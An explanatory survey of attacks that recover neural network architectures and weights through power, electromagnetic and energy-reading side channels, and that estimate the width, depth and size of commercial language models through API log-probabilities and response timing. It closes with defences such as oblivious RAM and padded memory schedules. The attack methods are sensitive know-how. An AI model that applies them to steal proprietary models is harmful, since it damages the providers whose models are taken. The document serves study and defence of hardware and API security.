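Renting a whole server keeps spy programs off it, but its chips still draw power and emit electromagnetic radiation while they run a neural network. An attacker can measure either with a sensor, or sometimes read the power figures that a processor reports. Since 2018, researchers have used such measurements to recover architectures from microcontrollers, GPUs and a small commercial AI accelerator, but weights have been much harder to recover.

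### Microcontrollers

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), the first version of *CSI NN*, describes attacks on small fully connected networks running on two microcontrollers, the simple processors inside many household devices. A microcontroller works through a network in sequence, so each output number it calculates produces a separate pattern in the recording. The attacker can count the layers and the outputs in each by looking at one or a few recordings.

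An attacker can identify the activation function from how long it takes to compute. Some functions use exponentials and divisions, whose running time depends on the input, and each function has its own pattern of delays.

Recovering weights requires statistics and many more traces. The attacker feeds the network known inputs. For every possible value of one weight, they multiply that value by each input and predict how much power the chip would use to handle the product. They keep the value whose predictions best match the measurements. This technique, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption. Batina and colleagues used it to estimate weights to within 0.01.

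### A magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) attacked networks with hundreds of steps on Nvidia GPUs. By their account, the networks in *CSI NN* had at most seven layers. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings per second. The current in the cable rises and falls with the GPU's workload. The signal drops sharply between steps of the network because the GPU briefly waits for all its cores to finish.

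The attack first labels each reading with a type of step, such as convolution or addition. It uses a neural network that also considers the readings before and after, much as Hu and colleagues did with kernels. On a Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. Convolutions raised that average considerably, because they made up about three quarters of the readings and were almost always labelled correctly. Rarer, shorter steps scored far lower, with an F1 of 0.50 for average pooling and 0.59 for the sigmoid activation function.

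The attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 test networks. The error averaged 11.8% of the sequence's length across all 64, so it must have averaged about 31% across the other 24.

A second group of neural networks estimates each layer's dimensions from the shape and length of its part of the signal. It also uses the signal from the activation function that follows, because the time that function takes depends on how many values the layer outputs. These estimates were correct for 96% to 97% of convolutional layers on average, but a few errors can result in adjacent layers with incompatible dimensions.

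To fix this, Maia and colleagues used integer programming, a method for finding the best whole-number solution under a set of constraints. If x* is the estimate of a dimension and x is its final value, the solver minimises:

- the sum of (x − x*)² over all dimensions in the network

Each layer's input size must equal the previous layer's output size, and the filter, padding and stride must satisfy the width equation. Suppose the attack estimates that one layer's output is 26 wide and the next layer's input is 28 wide. If the other constraints allow it, the solver sets both to 27, because the squared changes then add up to 1 + 1 = 2, whereas changing only one estimate to match the other would give 4.

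Another constraint is that filters must have an odd width. This would have ruled out the 10×10 filters that fit the memory traffic of AlexNet's second layer, but it would also rule out the correct architecture for any network that uses filters with an even width.

Maia and colleagues checked their results by training seven reconstructed image classifiers and comparing them with the originals. Most were about as accurate as the originals, but the reconstructed AlexNet scored about 85% on each of four GPUs, compared with 81.7% for the original. This consistent gap suggests that the reconstruction is a different network. Equal accuracy also wouldn't prove that two architectures are the same.

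The attacker also has to know the input size, and the network has to process a large batch, around 64 to 96 images for typical classifiers, to keep the GPU busy enough for a clear signal. The sensor doesn't reveal where data goes. It can detect that the GPU added two outputs but not which ones, so the attack assumes that the network is essentially a chain.

Ideally, the attacker trains on the same GPU model that the victim uses. When Maia and colleagues left the victim's GPU model out of the training data, the share of correctly labelled readings ranged from 61.3% on an old GTX 960 to 93.9% on a GTX 1080, which had close relatives in the training data.

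### Memory traffic as a radio signal

In ModelSpy, an attack from February 2026, the antenna can be in another room. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, exploit the fact that a GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly emit weak radio waves. When the GPU reads or writes its off-chip memory, the strength of these waves changes. An AM radio station transmits sound in the same way, by varying the strength of a steady carrier wave. In simplified form:

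- received signal = carrier × memory activity

Changes in the signal's strength spread it over a wide band. The memory clocks of all the GPUs tested ran above 6 GHz, too high for the receiver, but the researchers could detect the same network anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. They tuned to 5 GHz, just below the band that Wi-Fi uses. The receiver took 8 million samples per second, which software cleaned up and reduced to 10,000 per second.

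A transformer reads the whole recording and labels each of these points with a layer type. Eleven smaller networks then estimate dimensions such as filter size, number of attention heads and width. Each network makes an estimate at every point in a layer, and the attack uses the most common value.

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on five consumer GPUs from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series. The victims were 260 networks that weren't in the attack's training data. Some were variants of well-known image classifiers and of BERT, an early transformer for text, and others were random combinations of layers. Only 13,000 of the paper's 141,000 runs were tests, as the total includes the training data. With the antenna 1 metre away, the attack labelled 97.6% of time points correctly and got 94.0% of dimensions right.

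The first figure gives long layers more weight than short ones. The error in the sequence of layers, which Hu and colleagues also measured, is a harder test:

| Network | Error in layer sequence |
|---|---|
| AlexNet variants | 4.6% |
| VGG variants | 7.9% |
| BERT variants | 9.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% |
| ResNet-101 | 20% |
| Average for all tests | 14% |

Hu and colleagues' method had an error of 6.7% for ResNet-101, but it used exact measurements from a profiler on the victim's own GPU. Xiao and colleagues retrained Maia and colleagues' method on the same radio signals, and its average error was 49%.

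An average accuracy of 94.0% for dimensions also means that many reconstructions could contain errors. If a network had 30 dimensions and each had an independent 94% chance of being right, the attack would recover all 30 only 16% of the time. Even so, four reconstructed image classifiers came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, and the victim networks misclassified altered images made with reconstructed networks almost as often as images made with the exact architecture.

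Xiao and colleagues then varied the conditions for one of the GPUs, the RTX 3060 Ti:

| Condition | Time points labelled correctly | Dimensions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 metre from the GPU | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Victim uses a newer GPU, the RTX 4060 | 74.6% | 74.7% |
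| Victim uses TensorFlow, attacker trained on PyTorch | 66.9% | 65.3% |

The wall made little difference, but at a distance of 7 metres the share of correct labels fell to 42.3%. The two largest drops in the table came from training on hardware or software that differed from the target's. An attacker can fix the software problem by training on both libraries, which raised the TensorFlow result back to 95.0%.

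### The recordings of off-chip memory

The main obstacle to training such an attack is the lack of labelled recordings. A radio receiver isn't synchronised with the GPU, so someone has to match each part of a recording to a layer. Xiao and colleagues got around this by training first on DRAM traces, which are records of memory activity taken inside the GPU.

The researchers made these traces on their own machines with Nvidia's Nsight profiler, at 10,000 readings per second. Each reading records the level of read and write activity, with a label for the layer then running, but no addresses. They recorded 2,300 networks ten times on each of the five GPUs, a total of 115,000 runs. They then needed only 13,000 labelled radio recordings, from another 260 networks, to adapt the attack to the antenna.

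The radio signal and the DRAM traces rise and fall together, although the radio signal also reflects arithmetic and other activity. Without the DRAM traces, the attack labelled 92.5% of time points correctly instead of 97.6%, and got 86.2% of dimensions right instead of about 94%. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of memory traffic, because the attack without DRAM traces was also trained on far fewer architectures.

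Xiao and colleagues do not report testing whether the attack could reconstruct a network from its DRAM trace alone. It would probably do well, since they describe these traces as smoother than the radio signals and had to add artificial noise to make the two more alike. It might miss some layers that are easier to distinguish by their arithmetic than by their memory traffic. Still, the result suggests that a traffic log at this resolution would reveal a good deal about networks like these, even without addresses.

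Language models run much faster per layer than the test networks did. The test recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average and the networks had about 15 layers, so each layer took about 8 milliseconds and produced roughly 80 readings. Layers took this long partly because each network processed between 64 and 784 images at once. The 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H100 takes 0.13 milliseconds per layer, so a trace with the same resolution would contain only about one reading per layer, though an observer could combine readings from many tokens.

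Of the networks attacked, BERT is the closest to a modern language model. Xiao and colleagues also show a radio recording of a Llama model and expect the attack to extend to such models, but they don't report reconstructing one.

### Google's Edge TPU

The attacks on GPUs depend on training data that resembles the victim. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the Edge TPU, a low-power Google accelerator for small devices that is separate from the TPUs in Google's data centres. This attack builds its reference signals as it runs instead of training a model beforehand.

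The attacker records the chip's electromagnetic emissions and analyzes the network one layer at a time, starting with the first. SciTechDaily quotes Kurian as saying that the result for one layer determines which 5,000 signatures to compare with the next layer. GANRED also searched layer by layer, using cache traces.

*TPUXtract* recovers the type of each layer, the number and size of its filters, the stride, the padding and the activation function. Its reported accuracy is 99.91%, the highest of the attacks in this section. Like GANRED, it could fail on a layer that isn't among the options it tries. The attacker needs to place a probe near the chip, which is much easier with a device they own than with a server.

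### Power readings available to software

An attacker doesn't always need a sensor, because Intel and AMD processors measure their own energy use and report it to software through RAPL, a feature that helps operating systems manage power. Linux stopped giving ordinary users useful readings after researchers showed that RAPL leaked secrets. Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, found that programs could still get these readings from inside a Docker container, a common way to separate customers' software on a shared server. They also obtained readings from inside a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud. They reported the container problem to Docker in July 2023, and Docker acknowledged it and prepared a fix.

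RAPL allowed only 1,000 readings per second, too few to show clear boundaries between layers. The attack therefore takes a type of neural network designed to divide images into regions and trains it to divide the energy trace into layers. A second component accounts for the order of the readings.

The number of filters in a convolutional layer is hard to estimate directly because it can take so many values. Gao and colleagues noticed that the energy trace of a layer depends almost linearly on the amount of arithmetic. Once the attacker has estimated the arithmetic and the other dimensions, they can calculate:

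- number of filters = multiplications / (W_conv² × F² × D_in)

AlexNet's second layer performs 448 million multiplications, and dividing that by 27² × 5² × 96 gives 256 filters. A 1% error in the multiplication count would change the result by only two or three filters, so an attacker who expected a multiple of 64 would still find the correct number.

Gao and colleagues trained the attack on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others from common families of image classifiers, including ResNet-152. Each attack needed only one trace. The recovered layer sequences were 99.75% accurate, and the F1 score for layer dimensions was 99.60%. These results are better than ModelSpy's, even though the sampling rate was a tenth as high. One likely reason is that the networks ran on CPUs, which process each layer more slowly. The test networks were also similar to the training networks. An attack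 that used the processor's clock frequency instead of its energy use did about as well, and ordinary users could read the frequency without a container.

GPUs also report their power draw. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a 2025 survey, describes how Arefin and Serwadda told image classifiers apart without special privileges, using readings from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. But this is closed-set identification, a much easier task than Gao and colleagues' reconstruction.

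### Why weights are harder to recover

One recording can reveal a network's architecture but almost nothing about its weights. A layer's dimensions affect the chip's total activity for as long as the layer runs, whereas a single weight affects a few bits in a few registers while thousands of other calculations run at the same time. Maia and colleagues found that their signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers in it.

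*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from small GPUs for edge devices. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to tensor cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that specialise in matrix multiplication. The researchers held a probe directly over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network.

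*Kraken* needs a few hundred thousand traces or fewer, while *BarraCUDA* needs millions, because *Kraken* better predicts how much energy the chip uses. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and in a convolution, several threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs. *Kraken* adds up the expected energy use of all these threads, whereas *BarraCUDA* considers only one. The attacker also has to choose the network's inputs, setting three out of every four to zero so that the result depends on one weight at a time.

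*Kraken* includes a preliminary test on a language model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, running on an RTX 4090. An antenna up to 100 centimetres away picked up a separate burst for each token the model generated, so the researchers could count the tokens. Larger batches made the bursts longer. The researchers did not try to reconstruct the architecture, which they assumed the attacker already knew.

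Horvath and colleagues then tried to recover weights from 100 centimetres away, through a pane of glass. They took groups of eight weights, assumed that the attacker already knew seven, and made 2 million recordings to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three attempts. They say that exploiting this leak is not yet practical. They also found that the GPU radiated much more strongly at its memory frequency than at its core frequency. They tuned to the core frequency because they expected the weights to leak there, but ModelSpy uses the stronger memory signal to recover architectures.

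Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026) asked whether such attacks could ever recover a whole network. They simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and measures the chip's activity without noise. Under these ideal conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover the key of AES, a standard encryption method, but some of the recovered weights of a trained eight-layer image classifier were still wrong after 150,000 traces.

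Rounding can make it hard for the attack to tell similar guesses for a weight apart. A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, totals between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.008. Adding a product of 0.001 therefore leaves the total unchanged, and similar guesses for the weight can give the same result. The attack also relies on varied data to tell guesses apart, but the data become less varied in deeper layers as the network discards information irrelevant to its output.

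An approximate copy is easier to get than an exact one. With 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues produced a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original, even though many of its weights were slightly wrong. The 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough. The number of traces grew exponentially with depth, so this method seems far from able to copy a large language model, which has dozens of layers.

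Realistic noise made even the first layer difficult to recover. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in *BarraCUDA*'s measurements and simulated 12.24 million traces with it. They recovered 86% of the first layer and 76% of the second when the network had random weights and the attacker was given the correct values of all earlier weights, in line with *BarraCUDA*'s own results. Recovery fell to 34% and 2% when the network was trained and the attacker had to rely on their own earlier guesses.

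| Attack | What it recovered | Traces of the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues, sensor on power cable | Architecture | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues, processor's energy readings | Architecture | 1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, antenna at 1 metre | Architecture | 1 |
| Horvath and colleagues, probe on chip | 288 weights | Hundreds of thousands |
| Horvath and colleagues, antenna at 1 metre | Clues to single weights, with seven neighbours known | 2 million |
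| Qaiss and colleagues, simulation with realistic noise | About a third of the first layer's weights | 12 million |

The architectures in the top three rows cover whole networks, though not all are exact. An attacker must know a model's architecture before stealing its weights, so recovering the architecture could be the first step in a larger attack. Developers who fine-tune a public model often change only a small share of its weights, and Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target just those.

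### A hall of thousands of chips

These experiments used microcontrollers, edge devices, single processors and consumer graphics cards, whereas a large language model typically runs in a data centre on many GPUs, close together in metal racks. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop leakage to a distant antenna, and that an ordinary server case already provides some shielding. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU to recover a network's inputs. They treat physical access as a danger mainly for edge devices and describe the attacks it allows as infeasible in data centres.

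Interference could be a bigger problem than shielding. One Wi-Fi router a metre from the GPU reduced ModelSpy's performance by almost nine percentage points, even though it used a different frequency. In a server hall, thousands of identical GPUs would all emit signals in the same band, and an antenna might pick up hundreds of them within the 5 metres at which ModelSpy still worked fairly well.

How much the mixing of signals from several GPUs obscures the architecture depends partly on how the model is split among them. If each GPU computes a share of every layer, they all work on the same layer at once, and the layer boundaries might still be visible in the combined signal. If different GPUs hold different layers, their signals would overlap and be harder to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues propose separating them with several antennas but leave this to future work. High-bandwidth memory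 (HBM) may also radiate less than the memory on consumer cards because its connections are short and stay inside the package.

An insider could avoid most of these problems by attaching a sensor directly to one server. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a workstation with several, as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Other programs running on the same GPU were more of a problem, and effectively masked the network once they took up 45% to 50% of the GPU's capacity. A GPU that runs only one large model has no other programs to mask the model, although the model may be handling many requests at once.

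Power readings that the chips report themselves avoid the problems of distance and interference, since each reading is already tied to a particular chip. But these readings may be too infrequent to distinguish individual layers. At DeepTheft's rate of one reading per millisecond, an H100 generating tokens with the 8-billion-weight Llama model could process seven layers between readings. The total energy per token would still give some information about the model's size, but counting the layers would be hard.

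## Timing a language model through its public interface

A customer of a commercial language model sees only the answers its API returns, sometimes with a few probabilities, and how long they take to arrive. Anyone with an account can use this information to learn about the model's architecture, whether or not anyone logs the chips' memory traffic. In 2024, it was enough to find the exact width of some commercial models. Providers then restricted their APIs, but NightVision, an attack from July 2026, still gives rough estimates of a model's width, depth and total number of weights.

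### Width from the output scores

The last layer of a language model is a matrix that turns the numbers representing the current token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, which is how many numbers represent the current token. The Llama model with 8 billion weights has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so it makes every list of 128,256 scores by mixing the same 4,096 fixed lists in different proportions.

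Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2, and its fixed lists are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). One prompt might produce their sum, (1, 1, 3, 4), and another might produce twice the first list plus the second, (2, 1, 5, 5). Every other list the model can produce is a mixture of these two. A customer can therefore find the width by collecting lists until each new one is a mixture of earlier ones.

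Carlini, Paleka and colleagues measured width this way in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Rounding errors prevent any real list from being an exact mixture of others, so they ranked the independent components by size and looked for a sudden drop. They got the width right to within 1 for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

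Commercial APIs didn't return whole lists of scores. The API of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five likeliest tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised different tokens into the top five with each request, subtracted the amount they had added, and so pieced together the scores they needed. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models:

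| Model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked them not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used much the same method around the same time and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because faulty answers inflate the count and designers usually choose powers of two. That pattern isn't very reliable, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. They also guessed that the model uses about 7 billion weights per token, like most known models with a width of 4,096, but noted that a mixture-of-experts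 model could have many more in total.

The method reveals nothing about depth. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past the last layer, because the steps before it are nonlinear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes slightly further by showing that the same outputs can reveal a bottleneck just beneath the last layer, if the model has one.

### What providers still return

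OpenAI and Google responded to the 2024 attack by changing their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Restricting logit bias was more important than restricting log-probabilities, because Carlini and colleagues had shown that the attack could work without log-probabilities at about ten times the cost, while Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores without logit bias.

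For NightVision, Ellis and colleagues assume an API that returns only the log-probability of the token the model picked, with no logit bias. They describe this as typical of commercial providers, but APIs vary a lot. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 60 providers. They found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also reports that limits of up to 20 are common. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Gemini models return log-probabilities through Google's Vertex AI service but not through the native Gemini API.

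NightVision can't run on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the strongest models, because its first stage requests log-probabilities and sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use these features only when the model's reasoning is off, and they can't turn it off in these two models.

### How NightVision estimates width

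Without logit bias, a customer sees a token's log-probability only if the model picks that token. NightVision therefore sends the same prompts repeatedly to collect log-probabilities for more tokens. To compare prompts, it needs a set of tokens that the model has picked at least once for each prompt. The set must be larger than the model's width, so the Llama model would require over 4,096 tokens.

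Ellis and colleagues prompted the model with short strings of random characters from many scripts, including emoji and Braille. Ordinary prompts don't work for this because the model nearly always picks from the same few tokens. Strings like these are rare in training data, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and a high temperature spreads it further. In one example, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at the higher one.

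NightVision then arranges the log-probabilities in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token, and drops rows and columns until there are no gaps. As in the 2024 attack, the number of independent rows gives the width. But the table covers only part of the vocabulary and contains rounding errors, so the components shrink gradually instead of dropping suddenly. NightVision therefore estimates the width from the sharpest bend in the curve, rounded up to a multiple of 128.

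Ellis and colleagues tested the timing attack on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion weights. The estimated width was off by 23% on average, compared with about 41% for guessing 2,048 for every model. The estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12.

The largest errors, between 49% and 64%, were for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the search for the bend covered only widths from 1,655 to 3,077, so the estimate had to be well below the true 4,096. Ellis and colleagues think larger models like this one need even more samples.

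The average error for mixture-of-experts models was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest this is because each token passes through only a few experts. A simpler explanation is that none of the mixture-of-experts models they tested was wider than 2,048, and narrow models need a smaller common set. The 9% figure may therefore not apply to the much larger ones that companies sell.

NightVision is also very expensive. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the version of the 2024 attack that Ellis and colleagues used for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists prices of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attack using about 40 tokens per request, one of them output, would cost around $800,000. It would also take 10 billion requests, or almost four months at 1,000 per second, and the provider would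 probably notice that much meaningless text from one customer.

### How NightVision estimates depth and size

The second stage uses time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and getting the first token of the answer. During this time the model processes the whole prompt. Each attention layer compares every token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In a long enough prompt, these comparisons take up most of the time:

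- time ≈ β × L × d × (prompt length)² + α

L is the number of layers and d is the width. The constant α covers fixed delays, and β depends on the speed of the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues find both constants by timing open models whose dimensions they know. They then time the target model with prompts of different lengths. The time grows with prompt length at a rate of β × L × d, so dividing that rate by β and the estimated width gives L.

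The prompts have to be long. For the Llama model, the formula implies that attention doesn't take as much time as the rest of the work until the prompt reaches about 16,000 tokens. NightVision's estimates were poor for two of IBM's Granite models, which accept at most 4,096 tokens.

NightVision doesn't measure the remaining dimensions. When it has no information about the target's design, it assumes the proportions of the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which give 13d² weights per layer. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the total is:

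- weights ≈ 13 × L × d² + 2 × V × d

The formula gives the correct 8.0 billion weights for the Llama model itself. But it gives only 3.2 billion for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and 30.5 billion weights. Ellis and colleagues used a model's real proportions when they had its published configuration. An attacker targeting a secret model wouldn't have those proportions, so the published errors for total weights may be too low.

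For models with at least 3 billion weights, estimates of depth and total weights were off by about 53% on average, even when Ellis and colleagues used the true width. An error that large would put a 32-layer model at about 15 or 49 layers. Some errors were much smaller, such as 16% for depth and 14% for total weights on Qwen2.5-7B. For models below 3 billion weights, the errors were often over 100%.

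Timing predicts depth less accurately than guessing does. Most open models of this size have between 28 and 48 layers. Based on the paper's list, guessing 32 for every tested model with at least 3 billion weights would have given an average error of about 17%. Timing might be more useful for a model with an unusual depth, such as Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, but Ellis and colleagues tested no model with more than 48.

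A wrong width also affects the later estimates. If NightVision estimated the Llama model's width as 3,072 and its timing measurements were perfect, it would get 43 layers instead of 32 and 6 billion weights instead of 8 billion. When Ellis and colleagues used their estimated widths for the larger models, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for total weights. Oddly, the depth error was smaller than when they used the true width. The two averages may cover different models, or errors in the width and the timing may have partly cancelled out.

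### What makes timing unreliable

The main problem is that a customer doesn't know β. A model with 64 layers on one chip and a model with 32 layers on a chip half as fast can have the same time to first token. Ellis and colleagues tried to correct for this by calibrating on one type of Nvidia GPU and attacking models on another, and the average error stayed at around 50%. But the correction requires timings from several models on the target's hardware. A customer could get these only if the provider served other models on the same kind of system and the customer knew that it did.

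Providers also change the speed for commercial reasons. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra at its normal speed and in two quicker modes, Fast and Ultrafast. If the time to first token differs among the three, NightVision would calculate three different depths for the same model. Splitting a model among more chips or using a more efficient attention kernel has a similar effect.

Network delay is easier to correct for than batching. A delay that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt goes into α and doesn't affect the depth estimate, and a customer can average out random variation by repeating the request. But if a provider processes other customers' requests at the same time, a long prompt may have to wait or share the chip, and the extra time can grow with the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues didn't test a commercial API. They ran each model on a single GPU with one request at a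 time, so their results don't show the effect of batching.

Other features of commercial services affect the timing. Many providers save the keys and values from the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text comes in again. This shortens the delay, but a customer can avoid it by changing the first words. Safety checks can add time, and OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6 may pause for several seconds while classifiers review its output. Models that reason before answering generate hidden tokens, so the delay depends on how long they reason as well as how long they take to read the prompt. Ellis and colleagues turned reasoning off in their tests.

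Finally, the formula assumes that the work in every layer grows with the square of the prompt's length. In many layers of the Qwen 3.5 models, it grows only in proportion to the length. These models needed a different β, so a customer would first have to find out which family the target belongs to.

### Estimating size without timing

A customer can estimate a model's total number of weights by asking it questions. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the year a small museum was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its weights, and larger models can store more. Li measured how the share of correct answers rose with size in 93 open models, then used that relationship to estimate the size of 97 proprietary ones.

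The estimates are uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, so a model estimated at 600 billion weights could have anywhere from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion. When Li tested the method on open models, leaving each one out of the calibration in turn, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. A model that often refuses to answer will seem smaller than it is. But the method needs only text, so a provider can't block it by removing log-probabilities or adding delays.

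People also estimate a model's size from its speed and price. Li puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more, because they rely on assumptions about hardware, batching and software. In a mixture-of-experts model, speed depends mostly on the weights used for each token, while factual knowledge depends more on the total number of weights. A large gap between the size estimated from speed and the size estimated from factual knowledge would therefore suggest a mixture-of-experts design, but both estimates are too imprecise to give the number of experts.

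So a provider can't expect to keep the approximate size of its model secret, and may not be able to hide the width if its API returns log-probabilities. The structure of individual layers is much safer, because none of these methods measures the feed-forward dimension, the number of attention heads or the order of different kinds of layer. A switch to a new kind of attention layer, like Moonshot's in K3.1 Pro, might change a model's speed, but faster chips would also change it, so a change in speed alone doesn't reveal a new layer type.

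## Tests of defences that hide access patterns

Encrypting a network's memory hides the data but not where, when or how much the chip reads and writes. To hide these, researchers have tried making the addresses look random, making different networks produce the same traffic, and altering networks so that their traffic misleads an observer. All of these defences slow the network down, and attackers have already adapted to some of those that slow it less.

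### Oblivious RAM

*TENNOR* (2026), a paper on running neural networks in enclaves, calls a computation oblivious if its memory access pattern depends only on public information, such as the input's length. More exactly, an observer with limited computing power can't tell apart the access patterns for any two input sequences of the same length. Oblivious RAM (ORAM), which Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced, gives any program this property by constantly moving its data around.

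*BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design that arranges memory as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of data blocks, and the processor assigns every block to a random leaf. To fetch a block, the processor reads every bucket on the path from the root to the block's leaf. It then assigns the block to a new random leaf and keeps it in a private store until a later access overlaps with the new path. An observer sees each read follow a random path, unrelated to the path used the last time the same block was read.

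The overhead grows only logarithmically, because doubling the number of blocks adds one level to the tree, but it is still large here. The 8-billion-weight Llama model takes up 16 gigabytes, or about 4 million blocks of 4 kilobytes. Storing them needs a tree with 23 levels. If each bucket holds four blocks, the chip reads 92 blocks to get one. An H100 that normally needs a little over 4 milliseconds to read the model's layers would need almost 0.4 seconds, not counting the time to write the blocks back. Using one-megabyte blocks would only reduce the number of blocks read from 92 to 60.

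Better designs can't eliminate this overhead. According to *Exploring Differential Obliviousness* (2019), the best ORAM protocols already match a lower bound that Larsen and Nielsen proved. Constant overhead is possible if the memory can perform calculations and the blocks are large, but ordinary memory chips only store and return data.

Published figures for the slowdown vary widely. Hu and colleagues put the extra bandwidth at up to ten times and considered that impractical for GPUs, which depend on bandwidth for their speed. Guo and colleagues measured oblivious maps, which are databases with this kind of protection that can be searched by key, and found queries more than 2,000 times slower than in an unprotected database. Their own accelerator answered queries up to 480 times faster than earlier oblivious maps by keeping the bookkeeping in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they assume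 an attacker can't observe. A neural network reads its weights in long, predictable runs, so database queries are a poor guide to its slowdown.

ORAM also leaves a lot of information in the trace, because its guarantee covers only the addresses, not the number or timing of accesses. For the three models that each read 12.9 gigabytes per token, an observer who knew ORAM's overhead could divide the observed traffic by it to recover that total. Layer boundaries might still be visible if the rate of traffic changed between layers. The attacks on GPUs showed that an observer can identify most layers without addresses. Addresses matter more for finding the connections between layers, so ORAM would mainly hide those connections.

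The processor also has to look up where each block is, and these lookups can leak too. *TENNOR* uses the term "double obliviousness" for designs that protect accesses inside the enclave as well as those to outside memory.

### Fixed and padded schedules

Most neural networks don't need ORAM to hide their inputs, because they read the same addresses in the same order whatever the input is. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) presents an accelerator built on this fact. It encrypts everything it stores off-chip, and its memory addresses and timing don't depend on the inputs or the weights. All three researchers behind the 2018 attack on AlexNet also worked on GuardNN.

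GuardNN would not stop that attack, because its designers treat the network's structure as public and don't try to hide it. The trace generally changes with the architecture, though not with the weights. The untrusted main processor also chooses which operations the accelerator performs, so anyone who controls that processor can read the architecture directly.

GuardNN's encryption slowed a prototype running four image classifiers by at most 3.1%, and the designers say a fourth encryption unit would reduce that to 1.9%. The design excludes accelerators that skip calculations depending on the data. Mixture-of-experts models pose the same problem, because the token determines which experts the chip reads. Reading all of Kimi K3's weights every time would hide the choice of experts but multiply the weight traffic for a single token by 27.

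A defence can hide the architecture itself only if different networks produce the same traffic, which means adding reads and writes to the smaller ones. For example, a chip could read at a constant rate, without visible gaps between layers, and round the weight traffic per token up to 16, 32 or 64 gigabytes. The three 12.9-gigabyte models would then all read 16 gigabytes, 24% more than they need. A model that needs just over 16 gigabytes would read 32, almost double. The chip would also have to pad the traffic from keys and values, which grows with the conversation.

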